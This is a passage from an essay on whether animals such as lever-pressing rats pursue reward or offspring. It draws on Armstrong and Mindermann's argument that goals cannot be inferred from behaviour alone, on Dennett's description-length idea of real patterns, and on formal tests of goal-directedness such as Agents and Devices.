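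Wilson objects that unity is a matter of degree. In red fire ants, workers with a certain version of a gene kill queens that lack it. Okasha's approach suggests describing the gene as an agent that eliminates a rival, since the killing benefits the gene rather than the ant. Wilson thinks we can still describe the worker as the agent, because we treat a person as one agent despite their conflicting motives. If he is right, an animal whose reward system sometimes works against its fitness can still count as an agent pursuing offspring, and we need some other way to decide how much conflict is too much.

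In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), the biologist Andy Gardner argues that Okasha worries too much about whether organisms really resemble agents. Biologists who model rabbit populations use fractional numbers of rabbits, and nobody objects that half a rabbit can't exist. Gardner judges the idea of organisms as agents by whether it leads to testable predictions. To calculate the best clutch size, a biologist has to say whose goal the clutch serves and what that goal is, but doesn't have to believe that any real bird lays the best clutch. Gardner likewise interprets mathematical results about selection as describing an organism's goal rather than how close the organism comes to reaching it.

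Two descriptions can also be equally good. When a white blood cell swallows a bacterium, we can treat either the cell or the whole body as the agent. The cells in a body are genetically identical, so what is best for the cell is best for the body, and both descriptions make the same predictions. Okasha would still ask whether the trait is an adaptation of the cell or of the body.

Gardner's standard supports the offspring view as a working method for wild animals, where it has a good record, but not in lever experiments, where the two views lead to different predictions. Even someone who cares only about prediction therefore has a reason to care about mechanisms, since two descriptions that have agreed in every setting so far may disagree in the next one, and knowing the mechanism can help us see where.

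None of the four views about reward and offspring depends on the stronger claim, made by some writers, that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither physiology nor natural selection can explain. *Biological agency* argues that this claim is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

Even if we had watched a rat so thoroughly that we could predict everything she would ever do, we would not know what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about computer programs that try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but the mathematics applies to any creature that acts.

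They divide the source of the behaviour into two parts. The reward function R assigns a score to each action in each situation. (Here it can represent any goal, including offspring.) The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the creature's mistakes and biases. If the behaviour is π, then

p(R) = π

We observe only π. Whatever R we choose, there is some p that makes the equation true, because a planner could produce π while ignoring R entirely. A rat that presses a lever while her pups grow cold could therefore be any of these:

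| What the rat wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| As much reward as possible | Well |
| As many offspring as possible | Well, except that she thinks pressing the lever leads to pups |
| As little reward as possible | As badly as possible, so she always picks the worst action for her purpose |
| Nothing | She would press the lever whatever she wanted |
| To do exactly what she is doing | By taking whichever action she wants most at that moment |

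The first two rows describe a clever reward-seeker and a misinformed offspring-seeker. The others look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't exclude them by preferring the simplest explanation when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program for the rat's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. No pair of a planner and a goal can be much shorter, because running the planner on the goal produces the behaviour. Adding that the rat wants nothing and behaves this way anyway gives the fourth row of the table, and might take only 10 more bits. At 1,010 bits, that explanation would be about as short as any could be. The third row is only a few bits longer than the first, because it just reverses both the goal and the planner.

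Armstrong and Mindermann expect more sensible explanations to be longer because human biases are detailed, though they don't claim to have proved it. In one experiment, people would pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates what people want from their mistakes has to include the size of each mistake.

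A short program for the rat could still contain something like a goal. It might score every action and choose the one with the highest score. But we couldn't tell from the program's shortness whether to call the scores the reward she wants or the number of offspring she expects.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one possible assumption, that apparent mistakes were good decisions in our ancestors' environment. They think it would be extremely difficult to apply, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Using it to show that people pursue offspring would therefore be circular.

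For a rat, it is more reasonable to assume that her beliefs respond to evidence. That would rule out an offspring-seeker who never learns anything from the lever. Brain recordings can also help, since the proof concerns what we can infer from behaviour alone. Researchers who find neurons that track expected juice have evidence about how a monkey plans as well as what it does. They still have to argue that expected juice is the monkey's goal and not just a step towards some other goal.

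### Counting the bits

Simplicity is more useful when two descriptions make different predictions. Dennett (1991) gives a visual example in *Real Patterns*. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, and then adds random misprints. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If there are only a few misprints, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine misprints would add about 90 bits to the rule.

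Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data. By this standard, the same behaviour can contain more than one real pattern. For a rat, "she maximises offspring" and "she maximises reward" might both be shorter than a list of everything she does. We can then ask which is shorter, and by how much.

We can treat a goal as the rule, and state how often the animal departs from it. If a description gives a choice a probability of P, recording that choice takes

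log₂(1/P) bits

Suppose a rat repeatedly chooses between two options, and each description has a stated error rate of 0.1. Encoding a choice then takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, if the description predicts it, and log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits, if it doesn't. When reward and offspring favour the same option, both descriptions need the same number of bits. When they favour different options, suppose the rat takes the more rewarding one nine times in ten.

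| Description | Cost when she takes the more rewarding option | Cost when she takes the option with more offspring | Average cost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She maximises reward | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| She maximises offspring | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 3.00 bits |

The reward description needs about 2.5 fewer bits for each of these choices. But it may take longer to state, since it has to specify how rewarding food, warmth, pups and electric current are. Suppose this takes 40 more bits. After 15 such choices, the reward description totals about 47 bits and the offspring description about 45. After 16, the reward description is slightly shorter.

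The choice between the two descriptions therefore depends on how often they predict different behaviour. Suppose that in the wild their predictions differ for one choice in 1,000, or about five in 5,000 recorded choices. For those 5,000 choices, the reward description would take about 42 bits, including 40 to state it, while the offspring description would take about 15. We would need about 16,000 choices before the reward description became shorter. In a cage with a lever, where the predictions might differ every time, 16 choices would be enough. The offspring description can therefore be the better summary of a rat's behaviour in its ancestral surroundings, and the reward description the better summary of the same rat's behaviour in a laboratory.

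The 40-bit figure depends on the language we write the descriptions in. A neuroscientist might have a short term for everything that releases dopamine in a rat, but need a long passage to explain how offspring, nieces and grandchildren count towards fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable here, and that switching languages can change a description's length by any amount. However, that change stays the same as disagreements accumulate, while the saving grows. After 1,000 disagreements, reward would have saved about 2,500 bits, enough to outweigh an extra length of 1,000 bits as well as one of 40.

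A defender of the offspring view could also object that the stated error rate is unfair. If offspring is known to be a poor guide when there is a lever in the cage, the description could give each option a probability of one half there. Each choice would then take 1 bit to encode, the reward description would save only about 0.53 bits per choice, and it would need 76 choices to make up the 40 bits. The defender could even set the error rate at the lever to 0.9, which would predict the rat's choices there as well as reward does. But this would mean that, when there is a lever, she usually does the opposite of what would bring her offspring, so it would be odd to call this a description of an animal that maximises offspring.

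### The cost of false beliefs

The more natural defence is that the rat wants offspring but is misinformed. If we add that she believes each lever press will bring her a pup, the offspring description predicts that she will press the lever. Suppose stating this belief takes 15 bits. The offspring description is then shorter than the reward description, since 15 is less than 40.

But then the experimenter offers her cocaine, and later water sweetened with saccharin. The offspring description has to add a false belief about each, which brings its total to 45 bits and makes reward the shorter description. This assumes that the reward function already covers all three. If every new drug needed its own entry in the reward function, the reward description would grow too. So the comparison depends on whether one measurement, such as how much dopamine something releases, predicts how strongly it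 will attract her.

The defender could replace the separate beliefs with the general belief that whatever releases dopamine leads to offspring. To state that belief fully, we would have to list how much dopamine everything releases, and that list is the reward function. The two descriptions would then be about equally long and make the same predictions, so we would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

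We can still separate the two descriptions by asking how the belief responds to evidence. Suppose a rat starts out thinking it equally likely that one press in 100 brings a pup and that no press ever does. If she revises her beliefs correctly, after 500 presses without a pup she should give the first possibility a probability of less than 1%. One of Olds and Milner's rats pressed many times that number in twelve hours. To describe such an animal as a misinformed offspring-seeker, we have to add that this particular belief does not respond to experience. It then plays the same role as the fixed liking in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, and it is hard to see what we gain by calling it a belief.

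The rat might instead believe that the pups will arrive weeks later, as they do after mating. Twelve hours of pressing couldn't refute that. An experimenter could leave the lever in place for several months to see whether she lost interest, although someone who thinks she is after reward would have to check that the current still had its effect.

This defence is least convincing for people who use contraception. They use it because they believe, correctly, that it prevents pregnancy. To explain their behaviour as a pursuit of offspring, we would have to suppose that they hold a false belief about something else, such as how many grandchildren a small family will bring.

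### Formal tests for goals

In *Agents and Devices*, the computer scientists Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to turn these ideas into a measurement. They compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. One treats the system as a "device" that follows rules for responding to what it senses, and the other treats it as an "agent" that does whatever best serves some goal. They give each kind a starting probability of one half, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the system's behaviour. The explanation that makes the behaviour less surprising gains probability.

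They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. One kind of explanation treated the triangle as an agent whose goal could be any of the balloons, and the other treated it as a device that could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. Both kinds allowed for occasional errors. The table gives their results converted into bits, so the lower number in each row marks the better explanation.

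| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Followed the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The fourth row shows that a system can count as an agent even if it pursues its goal badly. The result in the fifth row depends on Orseau and colleagues' decision to let the agent change its goal. Without that, describing the triangle as an agent took 133 bits instead of 44, which would have made it a device. Anyone who applied the test to an animal would also have to decide whether to allow for changing goals, since a rat's goals change when she becomes hungry or gives birth.

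The test gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device, but neither explanation is any good. With four possible moves, listing 100 of them takes 200 bits. This is fewer than either explanation needs, so by Dennett's standard the path has no real pattern. The test only compares the two descriptions with each other and doesn't measure whether the better one is worth having.

The same method could help to compare the third view with its rivals. The beetle on the bottle looks like a device that responds to certain surfaces, while a rat that finds a new route to her pups looks more like an agent. But Orseau and colleagues point out that some systems fit both descriptions about equally well. We can describe a thermostat as switching on the heating when the room is cold or as trying to keep the room at the right temperature, and the two descriptions are about the same length.

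Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a different test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. To apply the test, we change what an action leads to and see whether the behaviour changes. If we disconnect the electrode, the rat soon stops pressing the lever. If we remove the night-hunting predators from a valley, the kangaroo rats there may stay in their burrows on moonlit nights for the rest of their lives, but their distant descendants will probably come out. The test would therefore tend to pick out reward as the goal if we waited hours and offspring if we waited thousands of years, though by then the system that had adapted would be a lineage and not an animal.

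*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure of how goal-directed a system is. Roughly, it is how much better than chance we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, with some random error. A rat that takes the more rewarding of two options nine times in ten would score about 0.53 bits per choice for reward, out of a maximum of 1. We can also use the measure to search a class of possible goals for the one that fits best.

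This raises the problem in the last row of the table of rats, where the animal's goal is to do exactly what it does. If such goals were allowed, every possible behaviour would get a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining the goal over things other than the system's own actions, such as the resulting state of the world. A rat could then have the goal of getting her pups into the nest, but not of moving her legs in a certain order. They hope to extend the measure to artificial neural networks by using goals that depend on a network's internal states, so that the measure would no longer rely on behaviour alone.

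Anyone who applies any of these measures has to choose which goals to consider and how much weight to give each at the start. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probability depends on the observer's background knowledge. The title of a more recent paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), expresses a similar idea.

Kenton, Orseau, MacDermott and their colleagues worked with theory and simulated systems. Biologists have used a related method on live animals, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an animal's behaviour. In 2018 Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues applied it to nematode worms moving across a surface that was warmer at one end, and estimated how much the worms "valued" different temperatures and changes in temperature. The method assumes that the animal acts as if it were maximising some reward, so it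 can't show that maximising reward describes the behaviour better than maximising offspring or following a set of reflexes. Spurrett left nematodes out of the reward view, but we can still fit a reward function to their movements, so a good fit is not evidence that an animal has a reward system.
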